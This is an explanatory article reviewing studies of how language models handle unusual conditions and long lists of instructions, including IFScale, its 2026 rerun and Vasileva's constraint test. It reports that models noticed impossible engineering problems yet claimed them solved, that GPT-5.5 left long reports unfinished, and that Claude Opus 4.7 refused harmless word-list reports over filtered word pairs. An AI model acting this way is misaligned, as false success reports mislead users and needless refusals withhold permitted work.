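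Scores that close to perfect can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made two of the tests harder. In one, every word to be sorted began with "i", so the model had to compare later letters. o1 did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the other, the messages were unlikely sentences, and o1 did better with a shift of thirteen than twelve. The probability of the answer also still mattered a great deal, with o1's accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

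o1 also wrote far more intermediate text when it formed words from second letters, even though its accuracy was practically the same. The same happened with the rarer cipher. In the other three pairs, it used about the same amount for both versions. So rarity can sometimes cost a reasoning model extra work without causing any errors, and someone who looks only at the final answers wouldn't notice.

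No one seems to have repeated these paired tests on the best models of 2026, and most of the tests are probably too easy for them. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) is the closest recent work, but it uses different questions, in which models must work out the consequences of an imaginary change to the world. All six models it covers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios, which the paper attributes to the more stable mechanisms in those fields. Familiarity could also contribute, but the paper doesn't measure how common each scenario is in training text.

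### Close variants of one instruction

A user who asks for "at least 400 words" would expect a model that can do this to manage "around 450 words" too. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested this by extending IFEval, the 2023 benchmark whose rules code can check. For each of its requests, they had a model write nine close variants:

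- three with the same request in other words,
- three with an extra rule that was compatible with the original ones,
- three with a changed condition, or a new task if the condition couldn't be changed.

GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original requests, but it followed the original and all nine variants for only 78.4% of them, a relative drop of 18.3%. GPT-3.5 fell from 61.6% to 27.9% on the same measures.

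Some of this drop comes from requiring the model to succeed on all ten versions of a request. A model that follows any one version 95.9% of the time, with independent failures, would follow all ten only about 66% of the time (0.959^10). GPT-5 did better than that because its failures tended to fall on the same requests. The drop therefore doesn't show that the variants were harder than the originals, but it does show that a score of 95.9% is a weaker guide than it seems to how the model will handle a slightly different request.

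Dong and colleagues also scored each type of variant separately, counting only the original and three variants of that type. GPT-5 followed all four 90.4% of the time when the variants reworded the request, 88.7% when they changed its conditions and 86.5% when they added rules. Changing what the user wants lowered the score slightly more than rewording the request. The added rules didn't count towards the score, so an extra rule sometimes made the model break one it would otherwise have followed.

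One result counts against the simplest form of the training-frequency explanation. Dong and colleagues measured how predictable each request was to two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tried to use this to predict which requests the models would follow. The predictions scored 0.50 and 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so knowing how familiar the wording was gave almost no help. However, McCoy and colleagues had expected the input to matter least, and this test did not measure how probable the correct answer was. The requests may also have been too similar in familiarity to reveal an effect.

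Several things made the models more consistent. Training a small model on close variants helped, while training it on general instructions made it slightly worse. More reasoning usually helped, though it hurt Qwen3-32B. The most effective method was to generate several answers and use code to pick one that followed the rules. With three tries, the small model Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the most consistent of the open models without this help. This method only works when code can check the conditions.

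### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations. The variations change the original's wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

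The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a whole family, a model had to get every variant right on repeated tries. The five averaged 85.8% on that measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they can answer the questions but don't do so consistently.

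Four tries at each of a family's four questions would make sixteen answers. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all sixteen right in only about 61% of families. The actual average is 85.8%, which suggests that mistakes are concentrated in a minority of families and that the models almost always answer the rest correctly.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers on this benchmark, so it should not be read as a test of rare conditions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% involved miscounting objects. Only 228 of the questions are purely text. The most relevant questions are in 13 families that test whether a model follows strict prohibitions or formatting rules that go against what it would naturally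 write. Just two families cover cause and effect and hypothetical situations.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including the small and cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd. The questions are therefore not a random sample of easy ones, so the scores are a poor estimate of how often a chatbot will get an everyday question wrong, though they are still a fair comparison between models.

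### Not knowing the rare case and answering the common one

In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one of them. The usual solution takes seven crossings. If the farmer has only a goat, the answer is one crossing, and a model that lists seven has answered the familiar puzzle by mistake. It can surely solve the simpler version. Failing to decode a cipher with a shift of two is a different problem, because the model may interpret the request correctly and still be unable to carry it out.

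The simplest way to tell these failures apart is to compare the wrong answer with the correct answer to the familiar question. In base 9, a model that gives 89 as the sum of 27 and 62 has done ordinary addition. (The answer can't be right, since base 9 has no digit 9.) In one example from McCoy and colleagues' formula test, the input was 328. The Fahrenheit conversion would give 622.4 and the rare formula gives 490.2, but GPT-4 answered 457.6, so it got the rare formula wrong without falling back on the familiar one. The cake sentence is similar, since none of the common shifts would produce it. These are single examples, but they suggest that at least some of the famous failures weren't cases of mistaking a rare question for a common one.

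Researchers can also check separately whether the model understood the changed condition, for example by asking which number comes after 8 in base 9. *Reasoning or Reciting?* includes such checks, and GPT-4 usually passed them while still doing worse on the task itself. A model that understands the rule may still go back to base 10 partway through a sum, so researchers also need to inspect the wrong answers.

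If a short reminder of the unusual condition fixes the answer, the model probably knew what to do but defaulted to the common case. If the model needs instructions for each step, it probably lacked the method. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports the second pattern for shift ciphers. Its method writes detailed instructions for the model, which helped most with the less common shifts. The paper suggests that this is because the instructions explain what to do when a letter goes past the end of the alphabet. However, GPT-4o got worse with the instructions when the shift was ten.

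Knowing a model's defaults would also help. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model is asked for the shift used to encode a message that contains no useful evidence for any shift. Its answers show which shifts it gives by default. If its mistakes on real messages leaned towards the same shifts, that would be good evidence that it was substituting the common case.

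Even noticing the change may not be enough. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs problems that have no solution with near-identical ones that do, so that a model can't score well by rejecting everything. Its main finding is that models can notice the flaw and still report the problem as solved. Consistency also varied between models. In one group, GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 solvable problems in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them all three times.

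The distinction affects what a user should do. If the model has learned the rare case but answers as if it were the common one, a reminder or a second look at its draft may be enough. If it hasn't learned the rare case, the information has to come from somewhere else. For tasks with an exact method, such as ciphers and arithmetic, McCoy and colleagues suggest letting the model run code, which works equally well for common and rare cases.

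### Trick questions and human readers

A reasonable objection is that many altered questions are trick questions. The goat puzzle resembles a famous riddle, so a reader might sensibly assume that the user forgot to mention the wolf and the cabbage. People also miss altered details. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many say two, although the ark was Noah's.

On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions that includes trick questions, nine people averaged 83.7%. The site's claim that people beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, has since been crossed out. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison, but their mistakes show that models shouldn't be judged against a perfect score. Many people would probably make at least one mistake if they answered sixteen versions of the coffee mug question.

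The objection is strongest when a question hides the change or imitates a familiar riddle. It is much weaker for the cipher and base 9 examples, where the request stated the unusual rule openly. Most people with unusual requirements also state them openly, as when someone asks for a recipe without gluten. Rarity in training is a plausible reason for a model to miss such a condition, but it can't be the only reason long lists of conditions cause trouble, because models also fail when they have to follow many easy rules at once.

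## Reports that must contain hundreds of given words

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models fail simply because they have many rules, by adding more and more easy rules of the same kind. Its benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes up to 500 given words. Any chatbot can work the word "revenue" into a report, so a falling score should be at least partly due to the length of the list.

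### How IFScale works

The words come from the annual reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A model picked out candidate words, and the researchers removed duplicates, variants of the same word, and words too close in meaning to others. They kept the 500 that were hardest for a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to predict.

Each request contains an instruction to write a professional report with several sections, followed by N lines that each read "Include the exact word" and then give a word. N goes from 10 to 500 in steps of 10, and each model wrote five reports for each value of N. Code searches the report for each word, ignoring capitalization but requiring the exact form, so "accountable" doesn't count if the list has "accountability". The score is the per-constraint rate.

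A model could get full marks by copying the list. To prevent this, Jaroslawicz and colleagues repeated the request whenever the answer had ten or more single words separated by commas, was under 20 words long, or was incoherent according to a judge model.

### How the 2025 models declined

The best of the 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9% of the words when the list had 500. OpenAI's o3 managed 62.8% and Grok 3 managed 61.9%, while GPT-4o mini managed 10.4%. All of these models have newer versions now. With 10 words, nearly every model was close to perfect, and Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three ways in which the scores fell from there:

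- **Threshold:** the score stays almost flat up to 150 words or more, then drops faster and varies more between runs (o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).
- **Linear:** the score falls steadily (Claude 3.7 Sonnet).
- **Exponential:** the score drops early and levels off at around 7% to 15% (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
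| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |

The drop in the last row is less striking when measured in words. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 39 words out of 50, 43 out of 100, 42 out of 250 and 43 out of 500, and took between ten and twelve seconds each time. The simplest explanation is that it always wrote a report of roughly its usual length, which had room for about 40 of the words. If so, its score fell because the list got longer.

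Something similar may have happened to stronger models with the longest lists. When given 250 words, o4-mini took 436 seconds on average and included 87% of them. When given 500, it took only 29 seconds and included 34%, which is fewer words in total. A gap in time that large suggests the model reasoned much less on the harder request, although response times also depend on how busy the provider's computers are. When o3 was given 500 words, its reports were only about 1,500 tokens long (tokens are the small pieces of text that models write), so roughly every third word had to come from the list. This made the reports less coherent, although Grok 3 wrote reports of similar length that stayed coherent.

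Models also tended to drop words that came late in the list. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the rate in the first third. This ratio was generally highest at 150 to 200 words and moved back towards 1 beyond 300, where models dropped words throughout the list. The results varied between models, although the researchers call the pattern universal. With 100 words, GPT-4.1 mini made over three times as many errors in the last third as in the first, while Claude Opus 4 made most of its errors near the start. Claude Opus 4 missed only about five of the 100 words per report, so its ratio is based on very few errors.

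Other tests don't show a consistent effect of order either. Kutomanov cites an experiment with 3 to 20 required words in which GPT-4 favoured words early in the list and a small Llama model favoured later ones. Vasileva found that order made almost no difference with up to twelve rules of different kinds. Putting the most important rule first is easy, but it doesn't reliably help.

### The 2026 rerun

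Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that newer models do far better. Arize reran IFScale in May 2026 after a conference speaker mentioned research showing that models struggle with more than 150 to 200 instructions.

Arize first repeated the original test on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same prompt and words. The scores were within 3 percentage points of the 2025 results for short lists and within about 10 points for lists of 500 words. Newer models included all 500 words, so the test could no longer measure their limits. Arize kept lengthening the list and ended up with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

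| Model | Words included | Other failures | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from a dip at 4,000 | Half-finished reports | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very high up to 5,000 words | Reasoning that used up the output limit | 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half at 5,000 words | Refusals | 1,326, including its use as a judge |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Falling from about 750 words, with nearly half missing at 2,000 | None reported | 56 |

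DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in the old way, by leaving words out. The other three models also failed in ways that had little to do with losing track of the list.

Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused to write anything. Arize traced this to a safety filter that reacts to certain combinations of words, such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Longer lists are much more likely to trigger such a filter, because a list ten times as long contains about a hundred times as many pairs of words. Arize removed suspicious words from the vocabulary and still had to retry many requests. These refusals are a nuisance for users, but they don't show how many words the model can keep track of.

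GPT-5.5 sometimes started a report and then stopped, with a note that the full version wouldn't fit within practical limits. Arize quotes one such note, about a list of 4,000 words. The model's score also dips at that list size, and one or two unfinished reports might explain the dip. An unfinished report can be worse for a user than a refusal, because it may look fine until the end.

Gemini 3.1 Pro became erratic beyond 5,000 words, and often used its entire output limit on reasoning and produced little or no report. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found a related problem in Gemini 3.5 Flash with only 40 rules. When the request presented the rules as prose or a table, many answers had no essay, only the end of what looked like a check of the rules.

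Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, and its write-up recommends that software to readers who use long lists of instructions. It also did few runs. The 56 calls to DeepSeek V4 Pro cover every list length that Arize tried, so each point on its curve can come from only a few reports. I wouldn't rely much on the exact length at which a model starts to fail. The improvement at 500 words is much more convincing, because it is very large and Arize reproduced the old scores first. Still, the "order of magnitude" in the title doesn't fit every model, since DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around three times the length at which the 2025 models had problems.

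These rates are also per constraint, so a report that scores 99% on 5,000 words is still missing 50 of them. Eliav tested essays with 10 to 160 rules, mostly words to include or avoid, and counted an essay as a success only if it met every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40, and none with 80. If failures were independent, 24% at 40 rules would mean meeting each rule about 96.5% of the time, which would be an excellent score on IFScale.

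### Replacing words in a meaningless text

Kutomanov's objection to tests that keep adding constraints also applies to IFScale. IFScale rejects a bare list of the 500 words, which would be trivial to write, so the difficulty lies in fitting them all into one sensible report. Some words also suit a business report better than others, and a judge model decides which reports count.

In Kutomanov's own test, the model edits a meaningless sequence of short nouns instead of writing a report. It receives a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", which means it must change every "lake" to "stone", and it must copy all words without a rule exactly. The replacement words never occur in the original text and have no rules of their own, so following one rule doesn't change what another requires. Code can work out the correct word at every position, and each word that needs replacing counts as a separate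 trial.

This is a cleaner measure of load, but so far Kutomanov has applied it only to GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. The test used 2,958 requests, with up to 256 rules and texts of up to 10,240 words, for a total of 642,430 trials. Kutomanov estimates that the model can follow about 37 rules with 95% accuracy, or 18 to 19 if every word in the text needs replacing.

The figure of 37 comes from adding up the estimated loss of accuracy from every rule in the list, under ideal conditions in which the text is short and few words need replacing. It isn't the point at which Kutomanov saw accuracy drop to 95%. A single replacement is affected only by the length of the list and its own rule's place in it, and by the same estimates, GPT-4o mini would apply even the 37th rule correctly almost every time under those conditions. The figure could be useful for comparing models, but there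 are no figures for other models yet. The test cost $6 for GPT-4o mini, and Kutomanov estimates that it would cost about $9,500 for GPT-6 Astra.

Each doubling of the number of rules lowered the odds of a correct replacement by about a third. A rule's position in the list had a separate effect. The odds were about the same for the first eight rules, but for rules 65 to 128 they were only around a third of those for the first rule.

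Accuracy also depended heavily on the share of words that needed replacing. Given eight rules, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right when the text was made up of eight different words, but almost all of them right when it was made up of 64, even though that text was longer. So the number of rules is a poor measure of difficulty unless you also know how often the model has to apply them.

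In 33.6% of requests, the model lost its place in the text by skipping or merging lines or by stopping early. That share partly reflects how many long texts Kutomanov chose to include. Each doubling of the text's length multiplied the odds of the model losing its place by about 11. For texts of the same length and with the same share of words to replace, the number of rules made no difference. Long answers can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the number of rules, and the same might be true of half-finished reports with thousands of required words.

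IFScale also tested GPT-4o mini, so a rough comparison is possible. Going from 10 to 50 required words cut the model's odds of including each word about eightfold. By Kutomanov's estimates, going from 10 to 50 replacement rules would cut its odds of a correct replacement only three- or fourfold, if nothing else changed. This fits the objection that part of the decline in IFScale comes from the difficulty of writing the report. Kutomanov warns that other models may behave quite differently.

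### What a list of words leaves out

Rules that require a report to include given words are among the easiest to follow. They are all alike, so a method that works for the first word works for the rest. Also, once "revenue" has appeared, nothing later in the report can break that rule, whereas a recipe that needs exactly six numbered steps can still fail on its last line.

The rules in IFScale never conflict either. Including "revenue" doesn't stop a model from including "logistics", and the report can be as long as the model's output limit allows. Eliav's essays had less freedom, because five fixed rules set the length, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. Most essays met all their rules when there were 10 in total, but with 80, almost none met even the five fixed rules. One likely reason is that dozens of required words are hard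 to fit into an essay of limited length.

The 2026 models in Arize's test could include 500 given words without missing any, and the best could include thousands, so the claim that models lose track of a long list of instructions is out of date. A general limit on how many instructions models can hold is also a poor explanation for failures on short lists. Vasileva found that even the best models become unreliable at roughly six mixed rules.

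Arize concludes more broadly that a prompt with 2,000 instructions will probably work, though it acknowledges that including words is only a proxy for following instructions in general. Many instructions that developers write for AI systems have the form "if the user says X, do Y". To follow one, a model has to recognize when the condition applies, which IFScale doesn't test.

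## Short texts under several different rules at once

A long list of required words repeats one kind of rule, but ordinary requests more often mix a few kinds, such as a length, a layout and a word to avoid. Each rule limits how the model can meet the others. Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which Vasileva released in August 2026, is the most detailed test of such mixtures.

### How the test works

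Each request is for a short text on a given topic that follows one to twelve rules. Vasileva drew the rules from 36 types, all checkable by code. They include exact numbers of words or sentences, required and forbidden words, tables, small logic puzzles, and patterns such as starting each sentence with the last word of the previous sentence.

The sample request from the first section, for an essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", shows how differently the rules behave. "Wind and solar farms cut carbon" would be a good first sentence, because it includes all three required words at once. But the letter ban excludes "energy", "renewable" and "the", and it applies to every word. The model also can't be sure of having exactly three paragraphs until it stops writing. (The sample is harder than most real requests, which according to Vasileva banned only letters between the fifth and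 fifteenth most common in English.)

Code first rejected combinations of rules that no text could satisfy, such as a total of five sentences and three paragraphs of at least two sentences each. This removed about 32% of combinations of four rules and 98% of combinations of twelve. Fifteen models then answered about 4,500 requests each.

| Model | Per-constraint rate, 1 rule | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules | All-constraints rate falls below half at |
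|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 91% | 80% | 53% | 7 rules |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79% | 84% | 66% | 37% | 6 rules |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 4 rules |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80% | 73% | 50% | 24% | 3 rules |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 52% | 43% | 37% | 2 rules |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 17% | 15% | 12% | 1 rule |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer, and seven of those did so at two. Averaged over all models, each extra rule lowers the per-constraint rate by about 8% of its previous value, from about 72% at one rule to about 41% at eight (the rate with k rules is close to 72% × 0.922^(k−1)). The all-constraints rate falls much faster, to 5.7% at eight rules and 1.4% at twelve.

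### Which rules fail first

Adding more rules to a request barely affects how reliably chatbots follow some rules, but quickly makes them unreliable on others. The first column below gives the average success rate for each rule on its own, and the second gives its average over requests with one to twelve rules.

| Rule | Alone | With 1 to 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
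| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Include a bulleted list of a given length | 99% | 67% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Keep every word within a range of lengths | 82% | 47% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |

Vasileva explains the difference by how long a model has to keep track of each rule. It has to attend to a required word only once, whereas an exact word count depends on every word in the text. Consistent with this, reliability fell about twice as fast for rules about structure and order as for rules about particular words and letters.

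To support this, Vasileva compared each rule's pass rate with a score that gives partial credit. For example, a 48-word text fails a rule requiring 50 words but scores about 96%. A large gap between the two measures means that many texts nearly passed. The rule that no word may appear twice had an average score of 79% but a pass rate of only 28%. Rules with large gaps tended to become unreliable faster.

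Near misses aren't a direct measure of tracking, though, and there are exceptions. Only three rules kept more than 80% of their initial success rate in requests with eight or more rules. One was avoiding a given word, but the other two, avoiding a letter and never repeating a pair of words, have large gaps and apply to the whole text. About 71% of the violations of the letter ban came in the first fifth of the text, which doesn't look like a model gradually losing track.

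Another possible explanation is that some rules are easier to break while following others. Adding a required word changes the word count, and splitting a long sentence changes the number of sentences. Neither change is likely to introduce a particular forbidden word, which most short essays wouldn't contain anyway. This explanation fits most of the results in the table, but no one has tested it directly.

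Harada and colleagues tested how well models follow rules of programming style. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines of code within a maximum length 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 20% of the time when it had five other rules to follow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. One of the other rules required a copyright licence notice, which usually has long lines, so the conflict between these two rules may explain more of the drop than the number of rules does. The programs still worked about as often with the added rules as without them.

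A model can also interpret a rule correctly and still fail because it miscounts. In one request, Vasileva asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted the sentences, counted the words and made corrections, but two of the three pairs that should have matched in length still differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

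### Do the rules fail independently?

Vasileva attributes the collapse to many modest, nearly independent risks of failure combining into a large one, but most of GPT-5.5's decline came from following each rule less reliably when there were others. It met 98.4% of rules when it had only one to follow. At that rate, it would meet all eight rules in about 88% of answers (0.984^8). With eight rules, however, it met each one only 80.2% of the time, which implies that it met all eight in about 17% of answers (0.802^8). The older models that Harada and colleagues tested also followed each rule less reliably when there were more of them, which is why multiplying the success rates of single rules gave such poor predictions.

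Across all models, 5.7% of answers met all eight rules, far more than would be expected if meeting one rule had no bearing on meeting the others. Pooling strong and weak models explains only part of this gap, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for most of that part. One very good model can therefore raise the share of answers that meet every rule far above what the average success rate on single rules suggests.

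Differences between rules can have a similar effect. Suppose half of the requests had eight easy rules, each with a success rate of 75%, and the other half had eight hard ones, each with a rate of 7%. The average success rate per rule would still be 41%, but about 5% of answers would meet all their rules, almost all of them for easy requests. Differences between rules have this effect only if easy rules tend to appear together. If code drew each rule independently at random, the requests with mostly easy rules and those with mixed or hard ones would balance out, and the expected share of answers meeting all eight rules would again be 0.41^8. Vasileva's code rejected many combinations, which could have grouped some easy rules together, but the paper doesn't measure how much this happened.

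Vasileva also made a prediction from the success rates of the particular rules in each request. At eight rules, it was still about 4 points too low. (The same method is 26 points too low for requests with a single rule, where independence can't matter, because it uses success rates averaged over all numbers of rules. At eight rules this is a smaller problem, since the rate there is close to the overall average.)

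Much of the remaining gap probably comes from answers that fail almost completely. For example, a model might refuse half of all requests and meet each rule 80% of the time in the other half. If a refusal meets no rules, the per-constraint rate is 40%, and multiplying that rate across eight rules predicts that 0.07% of answers meet all of them. The true figure would be 8.4%, because the failures are concentrated in the refusals.

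Across all requests in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42% of the individual rules and Llama 3.1 405B met 46%. But Gemini met all the rules in 39% of its answers, and Llama in only 12%. Llama always put its answer between the required markers, and its failures were spread over many answers. Gemini left the markers out more than half the time, which led to the same grading errors as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. When Gemini included the markers, its answers usually met every rule.

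If two rules are positively correlated, they tend to succeed or fail together, which makes it more likely that an answer meets both. For example, a model that meets each of two rules half the time will meet both 25% of the time if they are independent, but 37.5% of the time if their correlation is 0.5. Vasileva concludes that no choice of rules can soften the collapse, because only one of 601 pairs has a clearly negative correlation, but this reads the sign the wrong way round.

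That is about the correlation between an exact number of sentences and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a given word. The acrostic also fixes the number of sentences, so a model that gets the number right has already met part of the acrostic rule. Rules that depend on the same feature of the text are therefore easier to combine than you would expect from their separate success rates. Under a standard statistical model for correlated successes (the beta-binomial), even the average correlation of 0.067 would raise GPT-5.5's expected rate at eight rules from 17% to about 24%.

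Near-independence also doesn't hold for every task. An earlier version of the study by Vasileva, with 30 rules and 14 models, found an average correlation of only 0.017 for text. In the same version, when ten models had to select items from computer-generated scenes under up to eight constraints, the correlation was 0.89, mainly because a model that misperceived the scene tended to fail every constraint.

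In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a pattern closer to pure multiplication. They tested 14 models on requests with one to three rules that code could check. The all-constraints rate fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, while the per-constraint rate stayed between 33% and 40%. However, they kept only requests that a strong model had satisfied in at least one of eight tries. This filter probably removed more hard combinations as the number of rules grew, which may partly explain why the per-constraint rate stayed flat.

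### Rules that clash

Vasileva screened out impossible combinations of rules, but people who write long lists of instructions often don't. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew up to 20 rules at a time at random from a set of 22 that code could check, without checking whether they were compatible. They gave models these rules along with requests for everyday advice, solutions to maths problems, or computer code.

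With one rule, the per-constraint rate on the advice task was about 96% for all three models. With 20 rules, it was 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. The models' ranking depended on the task. On computer code, GPT-5-mini scored 44%, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These figures partly measure contradictions between the rules. Two of the rules are "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words", and a random selection of 20 of the 22 rules includes both about 82% of the time. Anand and Chattaraj identified 15 pairs, out of 231, that can't both be followed. Nine of these involve JSON, a strict data format that doesn't allow ordinary headings or a closing line outside the data.

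In one example with eight rules, GPT-5-mini returned valid JSON but broke four other rules. The response lacked a closing summary line, a heading for assumptions and a short title, and it contained some capital letters. JSON permits lowercase text and line breaks, so the model could probably have included the title and avoided the capitals. If it had ignored the JSON rule, it could have broken only that rule instead of four. The per-constraint rate can therefore be higher when a model breaks the rule that causes the most conflicts.

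Models also sometimes failed pairs of rules that they could have satisfied together. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never managed to combine exactly five bullet points with a section on assumptions. Anand and Chattaraj estimate that about 12% of the possible pairs fail together more often than expected, but their reported uncertainty range of 4.6% to 11.6% doesn't contain that estimate. The ranking of pairs by difficulty was somewhat similar across models and tasks, which is better evidence than the percentage that some clashes are real.

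Vasileva also included some impossible requests to see which rule models would break. When a required word contained the forbidden letter, models usually used the word anyway. Someone who accidentally gives a chatbot contradictory rules may therefore get an answer that follows the more concrete rule, with no warning that it breaks the other.

### More realistic rules

Poor results on rules that few people need, such as writing sentences whose lengths form a palindrome, may reveal little about how well models handle ordinary writing. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, tried to address this with MOSAIC, a test with up to 20 rules that a business might use. Models wrote marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries or staff memos about products such as earbuds and savings accounts. The rules included keeping paragraphs short, using a given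 tone, describing features correctly and avoiding superlatives without evidence.

The seven models, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old. They followed rules such as having a clear purpose and avoiding contradictions at least 99% of the time. Keeping reading ease within a target range was much harder, with success rates from 42% to 81%. Results for a single rule could also vary widely between models. When asked to organize its text into lists with dashes, Llama 3.3 70B did so 99% of the time, while a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 7% of the time.

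Generous grading may partly explain the near-perfect figures. GPT-4o mini scored compliance with the rules about meaning from 1 to 10, and half marks were enough to pass. Human graders agreed with it 82% to 83% of the time and with each other 94% of the time.

As in the other tests, some rules made others harder to follow. Models that had to use given keywords were less likely to reach the target for reading ease, presumably because the keywords made the text harder to read. Nearly all the models met a smaller share of the rules when a request had more than 15.

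Purpura and colleagues report that most models followed rules near the start of the list more reliably. But their figure for each position averages over every request long enough to have a rule there, so the figure for the first position includes short, easy lists, while the figure for the twentieth comes only from lists of 20. This alone could make later rules look harder to follow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral did better on later rules, which list length can't easily explain. Vasileva's finding that order hardly matters is more reliable because it comes from comparing positions within lists of the same length.

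Xu and colleagues provide the best comparison between formal and everyday rules. Besides requests with formal rules that code could check, they wrote a second set with everyday requirements, such as keeping to a persona or writing for a particular audience, which were mostly graded by judge models. The same 14 models met 90.6% of the everyday requirements, compared with 37.5% of the formal rules. Low scores on strange formatting rules therefore exaggerate how often a model will fail ordinary rules.

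The share of responses that met every requirement fell from 75.7% for requests with one to three requirements to 28.3% for those with 15 to 20. That is much better than the results for formal rules, but a response to a request with 15 ordinary requirements would still usually miss at least one.

Results like these, which rely on a model as the judge, may be too optimistic. Harada and colleagues' writing test, ManyIFEval, gives each of 216 tasks between one and ten compatible rules, so the task stays the same as the list grows. GPT-4o became more lenient as a judge when there were more rules. With five rules, it passed 81.5% of answers, while checks written in code passed 57.4%, a gap of 24 points. With ten rules, the gap was 44 points, which would hide much of the effect of longer lists that such studies are meant to measure.

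The error may be smaller for rules about tone or audience, since GPT-4o was judging word counts and similar rules that code can check better. Newer judges also differ less from each other. Judging the same answers in Xu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a pass rate of 68.1% and GPT-5.5 gave 61.2%. The two judges ranked the models almost identically, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages.

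### Planning, checking and trying again

Asking models to plan first made no consistent difference when Vasileva tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro against a control that had the same allowance of text but no instruction to plan. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with planning, falling below half at seven rules instead of eight. Planning should have helped if models fail because they don't organize their answer around the rules.

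Reasoning itself can still help. When Xu and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3.5 27B, its all-constraints rate rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, though the model wrote roughly eight times as much text. GPT-OSS 120B improved from 12.7% at its lowest reasoning setting to 23.1% at its highest. It may be that the extra room for reasoning produces the improvement, and that a model which already has this room gains little from an instruction to make a plan.

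Vasileva also had three models check and revise their own drafts. This raised the share of fully correct answers by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not change it for Claude 4.7 Opus. GPT-5.5's limit rose from seven rules to eight.

Trying again helped more, but less than it would have if the tries were independent. Vasileva gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick five tries at each request and counted the request as solved if any answer met every rule. A model that meets every rule a third of the time should succeed at least once in five independent tries about 87% of the time, a gain of 53 points. Predicted gains peaked at 51 to 54 points, but the models gained at most 22 to 24.

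The five answers were almost always different texts, but they tended to fail on the same requests. Some requests are much easier than others for a given model, so successes cluster in the easier ones. This also helps explain why so many answers in the main test met all eight rules.

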